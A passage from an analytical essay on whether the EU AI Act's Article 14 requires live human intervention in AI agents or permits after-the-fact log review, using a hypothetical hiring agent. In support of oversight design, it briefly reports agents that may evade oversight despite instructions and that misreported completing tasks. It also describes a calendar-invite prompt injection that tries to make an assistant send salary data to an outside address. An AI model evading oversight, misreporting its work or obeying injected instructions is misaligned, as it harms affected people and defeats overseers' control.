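A closer precedent is the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through digital platforms such as delivery apps. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law, so its rules are only now taking effect. Article 10, as published on EUR-Lex, has "human oversight" in its title, and much of what it requires happens after the decisions are made. Platforms must oversee automated decisions and evaluate their impact at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of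 discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, they must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

The directive also addresses the incentives that worry Laux. Overseers must have the authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing so. Article 14 of the AI Act has no such protection, so a recruiter who reopens 50 applications in a week would be safer from being penalised under the directive's rules.

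Under Article 11 of the directive, workers can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. For serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If a worker asks for a review of such a decision, the platform must reply within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks of the original decision or, where that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. A worker who asks for a review on the tenth day after the decision may therefore receive the reply after the deadline for rectification has passed.

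Article 10(5), however, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other equally harmful decision. Lawmakers accepted later review for many automated decisions, but not for dismissal. It is debatable whether rejecting a job applicant is as serious. A rejected applicant loses the chance of an income rather than an existing one, but an applicant whom the same agent rejects at ten companies may be no better off than a dismissed worker.

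The directive establishes that "human oversight" in EU law can include periodic evaluation after the event, but lawmakers thought this insufficient for the most harmful decisions about a person's work. The directive extends some of its data protection and transparency rules to recruitment, but Articles 10 and 11 refer only to people performing platform work, so it does not settle the matter for applicants. It would not apply to the logistics company's supervisor posts in any case.

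### A full record instead of control over each action

One argument for after-the-fact review is based on liberty and efficiency. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) argues that people should have a right to a record of what AI agents do on their behalf, just as they have rights of access to data that others hold about them. Zhang calls control over every decision "the enemy of efficiency" and argues that people should instead be entitled to a complete, tamper-evident record of every agent action on their own hardware, which others can verify. People could then delegate as much as they liked and still find out exactly what had happened.

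Zhang also built a program, PunkGo, that records agents' actions in this way. On a desktop computer, it typically took no more than 1.3 milliseconds to process and record an action, and it handled about 400 actions a second. The hiring agent makes three tool calls a second, so at that rate PunkGo would need about 27 seconds of computing time to record an hour of its work. Recruiters would need 80 hours to judge the same applications. PunkGo slowed down as its log grew, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical, so the real recording time would be higher, but still far less than 80 hours.

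Those figures cover only making the record. Reading every tool call from that hour would still take a person 30 hours. Sampling makes the job manageable, but a fair comparison with live approval has to include the reviewer's time, because a log that no one reviews doesn't provide oversight.

The liberty argument also depends on who bears the risk. If someone lets an agent reorganise the files on their own computer and it deletes the wrong folder, they suffer the loss and hold the record. In the hiring case, the agent acts for the logistics company, so Zhang's right would give the record to the company. But the harm falls on applicants, who never chose to delegate anything. The company's freedom to use its tools as it likes is a poor reason to give those applicants less protection.

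Zhang's design, too, lets users supplement later review with rules that hold chosen actions until a person approves them. Users can have a request count as refused if nobody answers in time. The record also has gaps. PunkGo stores what the agent reports having done without confirming that it happened. By default, it does not log actions that it blocks for exceeding the agent's permissions, so a reviewer might never learn that the agent had tried 50 times to open the payroll files.

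### Applicants who never complain

The main objection to relying on later review is that a right to contest a decision helps only people who know that it wronged them, and only if someone can still put it right. Applicant 417 receives a polite rejection email. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the company to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist in decisions about them, but they cannot learn from this that their score was wrong. Most will probably apply elsewhere. Even those who suspect a mistake may be unable to pursue it. Baum and colleagues point out that access to an agent's records is of little use to affected people who lack recognised standing and the resources to contest what it did.

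This is a strong objection to a system that waits for complaints, but a reviewer can check decisions before anyone complains. Suppose the agent rejects 1,800 of the 2,400 applicants, 90 of them wrongly, and nobody complains. A recruiter can check a random sample of 90 rejections in three hours, at two minutes each. The sample has about a 99% chance of containing at least one of the mistakes. If the recruiter recognises only half of the mistakes they see, the chance of finding at least one is still about 90%. If the mistakes share a cause, such as an unfamiliar foreign qualification, the recruiter can then search the log for everyone else it affected.

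Some mistakes are visible only in after-the-fact review. A single rejection of a 58-year-old applicant may look reasonable, both to the applicant and to a recruiter who approves it live. A pattern of rejecting older applicants becomes visible when someone compares hundreds of decisions, which nobody can do before the agent has made them.

Sampling is less likely to catch rare mistakes. If the agent wrongly rejects only five people, a sample of one rejection in 20 has less than a one in four chance of including any of them. Anyone the sample misses would still have to complain to get the mistake corrected, so a company that relies on later review needs a complaints procedure as well as a reviewer, and its rejection emails should explain how to complain.

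The part of the objection about irreversible harm has no such answer. The company can compensate an applicant whose CV went to a stranger, but it can't make the stranger forget the applicant's home address. For irreversible actions that carry serious risk, Nannini and colleagues consider later review insufficient and call for mechanisms such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact action. A sensible defender of later review would concede this and limit the claim to actions that the company can correct. The company could make more of the agent's actions correctable by denying it permission to send attachments and keeping posts open until the recruiter has finished the review.

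Baum and colleagues defend a combination of this sort. They think that reviewing overall patterns is too coarse by itself, because harm can build up unnoticed through many small actions. In their example, an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence might turn down one student's request for supervision after another as low priority, with no single refusal looking wrong. They propose that, before the agent starts, the person in charge write down rules, values and conditions for referring a matter to a person. The person in charge then checks the logs against this guidance and revises the guidance for the next run. Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14, including its provisions on being able to monitor the system and reverse its output.

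They are less confident that the approach would work in practice. Written rules and regular inspections could satisfy a regulator without changing anything. They think the record of agents already in use suggests that current systems do not meet the conditions their approach requires, which include following the reasons behind a rule as well as its wording. They conclude that if such oversight is necessary for high-risk agents and current systems cannot support it, organisations should postpone using those agents until systems can support it.

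## The case that people must be able to intervene while the agent acts

On the opposing view, people oversee an AI agent only if they can step in before its actions take effect. Supporters of this view can still value a Friday review, which may well improve the next week's decisions. But they object that it comes too late for the people the agent has already rejected, and that Article 14 of the AI Act protects those people too.

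### What the wording supports

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are "in use". A Friday review meets this requirement only if "in use" covers more than the hour the agent spends on the pile. One argument for limiting it to that hour is that Article 12 requires logging to be possible over the system's lifetime, and lawmakers could have used "lifetime" in Article 14 too if they had meant the same period. But a system's lifetime also includes times when it is switched off, and "in use" may simply exclude those. The European Commission's summary of Article 14 uses the phrase "during their operation", which slightly favours the shorter period, though the Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

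The aim of oversight under Article 14(2) is to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A recruiter who reads the log on Friday can't prevent a rejection that went out on Tuesday, but may prevent similar ones the following week. "Minimise" is also a weaker requirement than "prevent", so paragraph 2 does not exclude later review. Recital 73 gives stronger support for requiring that people can intervene while the agent acts, although recitals only guide interpretation. In the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, overseers should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene" to avoid negative consequences, which they can do only before those consequences happen.

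The clearest support is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, which requires the system to let its overseers intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Overseers who only review logs after the agent has finished can no longer interrupt it.

Stopping an agent safely takes some design work. For each rejection, the agent makes five tool calls. The fourth changes the applicant's status and the fifth sends the email. If the recruiter presses the stop button between those two calls, the database will list the applicant as rejected, but the applicant won't have been told. A safer design would finish the current rejection, or restore the applicant's earlier status, before stopping.

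Point (e) covers the ability to stop the agent and, like the rest of paragraph 4, applies "as appropriate and proportionate". A company could install a stop button, leave the agent running unattended and check its work only once a week. That would be hard to reconcile with point (a), under which overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation and to detect and address anomalies. A stop button is of little use unless someone learns of a problem before the agent has finished acting.

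Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Supporters of the stricter view can cite this rule as evidence that lawmakers did not trust later correction where a mistake could be serious. But the rule better supports their opponents, because it also shows that lawmakers knew how to require a human check before any action and did so for only one kind of system. Even for that kind, EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

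### Two articles with separate duties

The stricter view also relies on the Act making logging and human oversight separate duties, so complying with one does not satisfy the other. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, likewise lists record-keeping (Article 12) and human supervision (Article 14) as separate requirements.

Article 14(2) strengthens the argument by directing oversight in particular at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements set out in this Section". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, identify those requirements as Articles 9 to 13 and Article 15, which include record-keeping. Oversight must therefore address the risks that remain after the provider has built in logging.

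This refutes the claim that having a log is enough, but not the view that oversight consists of reviewing the log. Article 12 does not require anyone to do that review.

A supporter of the stricter view can answer that Article 26(5) of the Act already covers reading the log, because it requires deployers to monitor the system. If the logistics company's Friday review fulfils that duty, Article 14 should require something more, and the power to intervene is the obvious candidate. This is probably the best form of the structural argument, but it isn't conclusive, because legal duties often overlap and the same review could count towards both duties.

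### Actions that the company cannot take back

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed analysis of Article 14 for agents. It distinguishes retrospective oversight (reviewing actions afterwards), real-time oversight (monitoring and intervening while the agent acts) and continuous oversight (monitoring the system as a whole over time), and suggests that an agent may need all three.

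The paper does not support the strictest version of the view. Nannini and colleagues read "appropriate and proportionate" as leaving the timing of intervention to the risk management process that the Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system. In their reading, only Article 14(5) absolutely requires a human check before the decision, although they do not mention its exceptions. For other high-risk systems, the timing depends on the residual risk, the risk that remains after the other safeguards. If that risk is acceptable without prior approval, nobody has to approve the action in advance.

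After-the-fact review may not be enough when an agent's action is irreversible, because a later reviewer can only change how the agent treats the next case, which doesn't help the person already harmed. Where irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Nannini and colleagues call for confirmation prompts, an undo function where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

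The EDPS's TechDispatch on *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who argues that when public authorities apply rules by algorithm, remedies after the event are insufficient by themselves because the harm can be vast and irreversible. Smuha still wants those remedies strengthened.

Nannini and colleagues give emails to third parties, financial transactions and changes to live databases as examples of irreversible actions. Every rejection the hiring agent sends is an email to a third party, so all 1,800 would count as irreversible. A recruiter has to approve them only if the residual risk is also unacceptable.

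Leaving the timing to risk management has a weakness. The software firm, as the provider, assesses the risk first and has a commercial reason to find it acceptable. A regulator can disagree, but probably only after the agent has been in use for some time.

Nannini and colleagues also want the level of oversight to depend on the individual action as well as its type. Their example is a credit score close to the threshold for a decision, where a mistake is more likely to change the result. In the hiring case, a score of 59 deserves more attention than a score of 12. They add that no existing software fully adjusts oversight in this way before each action.

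The mechanism the provider chooses must work even if the agent does not cooperate. The language model inside an agent has learned from text that contains many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and its developer may also have accidentally rewarded evasion during training. Nannini and colleagues infer that an agent could evade oversight even when its instructions forbid it. They also cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. An instruction to "ask the recruiter before sending any attachment" is therefore a weak safeguard. It is better if the mail software blocks the attachment until the recruiter approves it.

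### Agents that drift

The firmest conclusion Nannini and colleagues reach is that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight and logging, if its behaviour changes over time in ways the provider cannot trace.

They don't object to every change. An agent that chooses between documented tools, or uses information from earlier in the same session, is behaving as designed if the provider foresaw and tested this. If the model keeps learning after the sale and the provider did not plan for that, the change may be a substantial modification that requires a new assessment. The hardest case is drift that nobody planned. Suppose the hiring agent keeps notes from one batch to the next, and over six months those notes lead it to mark candidates down more and more for career breaks, even though each week's scores look much like the previous week's.

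Drift is hard to measure partly because language models vary somewhat from run to run, so a change in the scores may mean nothing. To tell drift from ordinary variation, the software firm needs dated copies of the agent's tools, memory and rules, a baseline to compare its behaviour with, and a threshold at which it will reassess the system. Unless the firm can reconstruct how the agent was set up in March, it can't show that the agent running in September is still the system it assessed.

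Nannini and colleagues say their conclusion reflects the law as of April 2026. Article 14 does not yet apply to hiring systems, so a software firm has until December 2027 to solve the problem or take the notes away from its agent.

Drift supports the stricter view less than one might expect. A recruiter watching the agent live in September would not notice that it had become harsher since March, and so would see no reason to press a stop button. People find slow changes by comparing records over months. But drift also weakens any form of oversight in which people set the limits in advance and check later, because the recruiter who set the threshold in March relied on how the agent behaved then.

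### Blame without control

Legal scholar Melanie Fink published a chapter on Article 14 in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), the chapter organises the Act's requirements for effective oversight around the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. An employer can appoint someone with the right job title and still fall short on any of these.

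Fink, in research on public authorities, warns that civil servants may be formally responsible for decisions made with AI while lacking the time or understanding to influence them. Fink calls this setting the human up for failure. Likewise, if the logistics company's agent rejected older applicants unfairly, the company could blame the recruiter who was watching it and did not press the stop button. Nannini and colleagues also note, drawing on Fink's analysis, that more intense human oversight can go with weaker safeguards elsewhere. The software firm might test its agent less carefully if it expects a recruiter to catch the mistakes.

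The EDPS's TechDispatch advises organisations not to use overseers as scapegoats. When someone misses a critical alert, it recommends investigating why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage. An article in the JOLT Digest, which the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* publishes online, describes a "regulatory trap" in which a person breaches their duty merely by operating the system, because they cannot meaningfully exercise the control the law requires.

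These warnings are a problem for the stricter view, because the person most likely to be blamed unfairly is the one who supervises a fast agent live. A recruiter cannot judge an application in the second and a half before the agent sends the email, even with a large stop button. Defenders of after-the-fact review can argue that if a Friday review is oversight in name only because it comes too late, live supervision at this speed is oversight in name only for the same reason.

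The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument in a 1983 paper on industrial automation, which the EDPS's TechDispatch quotes at length. Companies install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge concluded that the operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules and can only judge, "at some meta level", whether its decisions are acceptable.

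That concession leaves more room for live supervision than defenders of after-the-fact review allow. A stop button is too slow to stop any single email, but it can protect the applicants the agent hasn't reached yet. Suppose the agent misreads the dates on applicants' CVs and starts rejecting almost everyone. A recruiter watching the rejection rate might notice and stop the agent after three minutes, when it has processed 120 applications and the other 2,280 applicants are unaffected. A recruiter who first looks on Friday will find that it has processed all 2,400.

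An override can be nominal for reasons other than speed. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. According to the EDPS's TechDispatch, advisers had the authority to override the algorithm but had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. A recruiter reviewing an agent's log after the fact could face all of these obstacles too.

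### What effective oversight would take

Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively, but the Act does not define the word. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), offer a definition that they put "boldly" as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The EDPS's TechDispatch draws four conditions from their work:

- the system gives the overseer a means to intervene and override it;
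- the overseer has the information needed to evaluate its decisions;
- the overseer has agency, and so is able to override a decision when appropriate;
- the overseer intends to reduce the risks, rather than, say, to get through the pile.

This definition turns Fink's warning into a practical test. If effective oversight includes moral responsibility, an overseer who can't fairly be held responsible for missing a mistake wasn't overseeing that decision effectively. The recruiter with a second and a half per applicant fails this test because they can't take in the information, and the recruiter who reads the log on Friday fails it because, although they have the information, they can no longer stop the email.

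Regulators will also need a way to check whether overseers can intervene effectively. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists with experiments. Using a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button is cheap but provides little evidence that anyone could use it in time. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and intervened correctly. That provides much better evidence, but it requires expertise and money, and the company might have to repeat it whenever the system or the staff changed. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if an auditor accepts a justification the company devised afterwards.

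A company with a fast agent will usually have to change the agent to pass such a test, because it can't train a recruiter to read 80 times faster. Slowing the agent to the recruiter's reading pace would work, but the company would lose most of the benefit of using it.

Delaying the emails is less disruptive than slowing the agent down. The agent can score all the applications in an hour and hold the emails until the end of the next day. Applicants who have waited weeks for an answer will hardly notice, and the recruiter gets a day to correct wrong scores before any emails go out.

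The company can also give the agent fewer permissions, for instance by not letting it attach files. This is prevention rather than intervention, but it serves the aim of Article 14(2) better than any amount of monitoring. Recital 73 calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

Finally, a recruiter can approve selected actions. Reading all 1,800 rejections at two minutes each would take 60 hours. If 150 of those applicants scored between 55 and 59, reading only theirs would take five hours. Nannini and colleagues add that only steps that depend on a held action have to wait, so the email to applicant 417 can stay in the queue while the agent goes on to applicant 418. But a serious mistake may produce a score of 20, and no one would review that rejection before the email went out, so the company would still need to sample the low scores.

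All of these changes make an agent slower or less convenient to use. On the stricter view, anyone who uses an agent for decisions like these has to accept that. The view is easier to defend in this form than as a demand that somebody watch every action, which would rule out most agents and might not protect anyone.

### No ruling as of December 2026

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether Article 14 requires people to be able to intervene while an agent acts, which is unsurprising because the article does not apply yet.

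The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines planned for 2026 on applying the high-risk requirements, which should cover Article 14, and on the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither set appears to be out as of early December. The technical standard meant to cover logging, transparency and oversight together is also unfinished. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that companies must provide a competent human overseer although "nobody says" exactly how to do it. This is a little unfair to Article 14, which lists what the overseer must be able to do, but the complaint is justified while the guidelines and standard are still pending.

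Data protection authorities have acted sooner. In February 2026, Spain's authority published guidance on agents that includes a "rule of 2". As Nannini and colleagues report it, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action affecting individuals. The hiring agent arguably does all three, because it reads documents written by strangers, handles their personal details and rejects applicants. But this is guidance under the GDPR, and the rule as reported does not specify whether the oversight must come before the action.

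The most recent official advice is the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group. The advisers would let lower-risk applications progress faster but recommend stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The hiring agent is high-risk and highly autonomous, and some of its actions are difficult to reverse. The statement supports the idea that reversibility should affect how much oversight a system gets. However, it is advice, and recommending stronger oversight does not settle when that oversight must happen.

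### Where the two readings part

Sensible defenders of after-the-fact review accept that the agent needs a stop button and that later review is not enough for serious, irreversible harm, while sensible defenders of live intervention accept that nobody can approve 40 decisions a minute. The two readings still conflict over the large group of actions whose harm a company can partly put right.

On either reading, a score can be checked later, as long as no one has acted on it yet. But in the hiring agent's current design, the score leads to an email almost immediately, which leaves hardly any time to check it first.

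The readings differ over the rejection email. A defender of after-the-fact review would say that the recruiter who reopens application 417 on Friday has reversed the output, as Article 14(4)(d) envisages. On the stricter reading, the rejection took effect when the applicant read it, and by Friday the applicant may have accepted a worse job. Under Nannini and colleagues' test, the answer would depend on the residual risk. That risk may be acceptable if the company keeps the posts open until the review is finished and quickly contacts applicants it wrongly rejected, but if it fills the posts on Wednesday, the Friday review comes too late to give those applicants another chance at them.

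That seems the most defensible reading of Article 14 as it stands. It does not require a recruiter to approve every rejection. But the company could hold the emails for a day with almost no downside, so it would struggle to persuade a regulator that sending them instantly was proportionate.

Under either reading, the company could not leave the misdirected CV to a later review. A stop button would not help, because the agent sends the attachment in a single tool call and the recruiter finds out only after it has gone. The company has to either remove the agent's permission to attach files or have a person approve each attachment before the mail software sends it.

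## The case for automatic checks before each action and human review afterwards

Some people propose dividing the work of oversight between people and software, because software can easily check 40 emails a minute against a rule and no recruiter can judge 40 applications that quickly. People write the rules, and software applies them to every action the agent attempts. The software refers a small share of those actions to a person and logs every decision with its reason. Someone later reviews the log and changes any rules that worked badly.

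Automatic checks are fast enough to run before each action. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes how to turn written policies into runtime checks, reports that each check takes microseconds, while the paper's hiring agent makes only three tool calls a second. Software for such checks is also becoming easier to obtain. For example, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announces an open-source toolkit for securing agents while they run.

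### One email from request to review

Suppose the hiring agent has rejected applicant 903 and requests to send the email, but with applicant 902's CV attached. Instead of passing the request straight to the mail server, a program with a runtime check passes it to the checking software and waits for a decision before sending anything.

The company has written rules for the agent's emails, which lead to one of three decisions:

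| Attempted email | Decision | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rejection to the address on the application, no attachment | Allow | The mail server sends it |
| The same email with a file attached | Refer | The software holds it until a recruiter answers |
| Any email to an address outside the applicant database | Block | The email does not go out |

The email to applicant 903 has an attachment, so the software refers it to the recruiter. The software detects the attachment from the request itself, not from the agent's account of the email. (The checks in *NOMOS* likewise use only what tools and users have supplied, never the model's claims.) The recruiter sees the recipient and the file name, notices that they don't match, and refuses the request.

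The log entry gives the time, the request, the rule that applied, the decision and the recruiter's answer. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends also recording which version of the rules was in force, so that a reviewer can reproduce the decision after the company changes them. On Friday the recruiter finds 14 such referrals, all of them mistakes, and the company takes away the agent's permission to attach files. The recruiter should also sample the emails that the software allowed, because mistakes that a badly written rule lets through will not appear among the referrals. If the company writes a new rule, the paper recommends running it for a while without enforcing it and logging what it would have done.

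Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a similar case. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send salary information to an outside address. The software refuses because the user's request covered only reading the calendar, so it doesn't have to recognise the instruction as an attack. The user can then confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow what the assistant may do. Surapani and colleagues prefer these options to a bare "allow this action?" prompt, which doesn't show people what authority they are lending.

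All this depends on the check coming before the action. Some employers use an outside agent service that supplies logs but no way to intercept a request. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, they can apply their rules only afterwards, which detects violations but doesn't prevent them. The logistics company should find out whether the service it is buying lets it intercept requests. It also has to decide what happens if the checking software breaks down. Where the law requires such control, the only acceptable default, according to the paper, is for the agent to stop.

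### Asking a person without stopping the agent

A referral needs a time limit and a default. *SARC* (2026) turns Article 14 into a sample rule under which an action above a €50,000 threshold goes to a person, who has 600 seconds to respond. If no answer arrives, the software refuses the action, which is also the default in *Nexus* (2026). Neither figure comes from the Act. The company using the agent chooses both, with its lawyers and the managers concerned. The logistics company could allow a day, because a rejection email can wait and a recruiter at lunch could miss a ten-minute limit.

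In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes, the agent can continue with other tasks while an action awaits approval. The software saves the complete request, sends it to the approver and carries out the saved version once the approver agrees, so the email that goes out is the one the recruiter saw. Nannini and colleagues add that the software should use current information to recheck any steps that depended on the held action before they run. They worry that if one held action stopped all the agent's work, organisations would be tempted to reduce oversight to keep the agent working.

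Letting the hiring agent carry on is also risky. It processes another 400 applications in ten minutes, and if the stray attachment comes from a fault that affects all of them, the recruiter may come back to hundreds of referrals. A sensible rule would pause the whole batch after, say, five referrals of the same kind.

The company also has to keep the number of referrals manageable. Surapani and colleagues would let low-risk reading go ahead with logging, check medium-risk actions automatically, and have a person approve high-consequence actions, including external messages. Taken literally, that would require a recruiter to approve all 1,800 rejection emails. The company needs a finer distinction, such as between emails with and without attachments.

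### Harmless actions in a harmful order

A check that covers one action at a time can miss harm caused by several actions together. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on the European Commission's discussion forum Futurium, Henri Sirkkavaara gives the example of an agent that can read, export and delete data. The hiring agent could have a good reason for each action. It reads applications to score them, exports a shortlist when a recruiter asks for one, and deletes applications that the company no longer has grounds to keep. But if it reads 2,400 applications, exports them to an outside address and deletes the originals, it has given the applicants' data to a stranger and left the company without a copy.

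*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes rules that take earlier actions into account. Each rule has four inputs: which agent is acting, what it has done so far in the task, what it proposes to do next, and relevant facts about the organisation's other agents. Ordinary access permissions typically use only the agent's identity and the type of action, so they can forbid all deletion but can't forbid deletion only of records the agent has just exported. The software can keep a few running facts, such as the most sensitive data the agent has opened and whether a person has approved anything, so that it needn't reread the whole history each time.

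Each rule outputs a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the proposed action would break that rule. The paper's formula for combining the outputs p₁ to pₙ is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the probability of breaking at least one rule if they are independent. Ten rules that each give 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.40, so the software could block an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kyvvu, a firm to which two of the paper's authors belong, is developing software of this kind, but its scores are currently ratings of seriousness, not measured probabilities.

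*Sapien* (2026) takes a stricter approach, in which the company specifies the sequences of actions it permits. The software allows a tool call only if the agent's actions so far, plus that call, match the start of a permitted sequence. This suits a routine like the hiring agent's five calls per rejection. It would be harder to use for an agent whose work varies, because someone has to foresee every legitimate order of steps.

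General rules can catch a lot of harm, but they also raise many false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested five rules on recorded agent runs. Each rule required approval before one type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules flagged about 70% of the runs in which an attack succeeded, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If they flagged 29.3% of the 2,400 applications, recruiters would have about 700 to read, which would take more than 23 hours. Kekatos and colleagues consider rules this imprecise suitable for choosing what a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically. They blame the recordings more than the method, because the recordings rarely included approvals, so the rules could do little more than flag types of action. A company that logs its approvals should get better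 results, though how much better is hard to predict.

Sequence rules may also miss some harm. An agent can combine facts from several permitted sources and learn something that nobody authorised it to know. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits this based on the agent's original task, so later review is the only way to find it.

### The debate on Futurium

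Sirkkavaara argues in a post that organisations treat oversight as settled before launch, once they have validated the model and installed a dashboard, although agents do harm after launch, through individual tool calls. Sirkkavaara wants every consequential action to be permitted, referred or denied, with the decision and the reason for it recorded in a tamper-evident log. Any risk score should come with a range, because a score of 0.4 calls for more caution if the true risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it is between 0.35 and 0.45. By this argument, neither monthly averages nor a review queue that flags every event satisfies Article 14.

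Sirkkavaara develops Vaara, an open-source tool of this kind, and so stands to benefit from this reading. Article 14 does not mention a decision for each action, and a company could give its overseers the power to override individual outputs in other ways. Evidence for each action therefore looks like a good way to prove oversight, but the article does not seem to require it.

Remy Wehrung replied on 29 April 2026 that responsibility begins earlier, with whoever gave the agent its permissions. If an agent can read, export and delete the same data, the company should first have to explain why the agent needs all three permissions. Wehrung also objected that checking software can be opaque, so companies would have to prove their compliance using systems they aren't allowed to inspect. Wehrung added that requiring clearance for every action would create a permanent "Turing police" and remove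 much of the benefit of using agents. As a comparison, Wehrung cited banks, which regulators supervise without reviewing every employee's keystrokes.

Sirkkavaara answered that a company's explanation for granting a permission is unverified until someone can see what the agent did with that permission. Sirkkavaara also thought that the way to fix opaque checking software is to publish it. Banks score every transaction for fraud and pass a small fraction to people. By mid-May the two largely agreed that justified permissions and checks on actions should be used together, although Wehrung warned that checks can be overloaded and supervisors can become desensitised.

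Wehrung has the stronger argument about the example. The logistics company could bar the hiring agent from deleting anything, which is easier and more reliable than a rule about deleting after exporting. But the company can't stop the agent from sending emails without giving up the automatic rejections, so Sirkkavaara's checks are useful for emails. These are the views of two informed people, and the Commission has adopted neither.

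### Whether a rule can count as human oversight

Article 14 requires that natural persons can oversee the system, and software that enforces a rule is not a natural person. The software can protect an applicant by blocking an email while nobody is watching. Writing the rule may count as overseeing the agent, or it may only make the agent safer beforehand.

Baum and colleagues make the best case for calling automatic checks and later human review oversight. In their proposal, people set the rules in advance, inspect the logs and revise the rules. They match this proposal to the abilities in Article 14(4). People can monitor the agent by comparing its records with the rules, and they can override or stop it by changing the rules or through automatic triggers that hand control back to a person.

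This case applies to the whole arrangement, not just the software. Baum and colleagues want the person in charge to set out values and reasons as well as prohibitions, and a ban on attachments is only a small part of that. The case also depends on people having written the rules. *NOMOS* points out that writing and maintaining them by hand can become a bottleneck, and proposes generating them from a written policy. A person would then have to check that the generated rules match the policy, or the claim to human control would be fairly weak. The logistics company also faces a legal risk. Baum and colleagues leave open whether a deployer that writes such rules might substantially modify the system and so become its provider.

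The case against relies on Nannini and colleagues' distinction between permission and authority. Software that blocks forbidden actions deals with permission. Authority means that the right person exercises informed judgement over a consequential action before it happens. Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring this where the risk calls for it. They also say the article requires effective oversight during use, not just a design that allows for it. To prove that its oversight was effective, a company would need records of whom the software notified, what that person decided and why. Surapani and colleagues similarly think a consent screen at the start of a task is not enough.

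Another argument for this approach rests on Article 14(2), which directs human oversight at the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. Runtime checks fit under two of those requirements, risk management and cybersecurity. If they belong there, human oversight has to deal with the risks the checks miss.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14(4) for naively assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Runtime checks make that assumption more realistic because they delay an action long enough for someone to look at it. This is a reason to value the checks on either reading, although it does not make the software an overseer.

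The more convincing answer is that the check is a safety measure and the human oversight is what people do with it, such as deciding referrals, stopping the agent, reversing its decisions and rewriting the rules. If the logistics company wrote its rules in January and nobody had answered a referral or opened the log by June, the rules would still restrict the agent, but nobody would be overseeing it.

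Even good rules cannot check most of what matters to applicants. The rejection of applicant 417 used the standard template, went to the right address and had no attachment, so the software allowed it. No rule about emails can establish whether the applicant's score of 41 was fair. The checks would have stopped the misdirected CV, which a Friday review could not have done. But applicant 417 still depends on a recruiter opening the application before the company fills the post.

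## What a log must contain to answer a legal question

Suppose applicant 417 complains about the rejection and the case reaches a regulator or a court. Someone will have to work out from the records:

- what the agent did, and when;
- on whose authority it acted;
- what information it used;
- which version of the agent was running, and under which rules;
- who could have stopped it;
- why it rejected this applicant.

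A plain list of tool calls answers only the first question. For applicant 417, it has five lines, from opening the application to sending the email. It shows a lawyer that the agent opened the CV, but not which parts of it the software managed to read. It doesn't identify the recruiter who gave the instruction or the model that produced the score of 41. It also doesn't explain that score or show whether anyone could have held back the email.

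Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't specify which fields a hiring agent's log must contain, so the software firm has to decide which of these gaps to fill. Surapani and colleagues think the law requires firms to be able to reconstruct the chain of authorisation for high-risk agents, though they add that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability rather than a particular design. Their reading goes a little beyond Article 12, which does not mention authority. But a firm that couldn't establish who had told its agent to reject 1,800 people would struggle to argue that the agent was traceable.

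### The European draft standard

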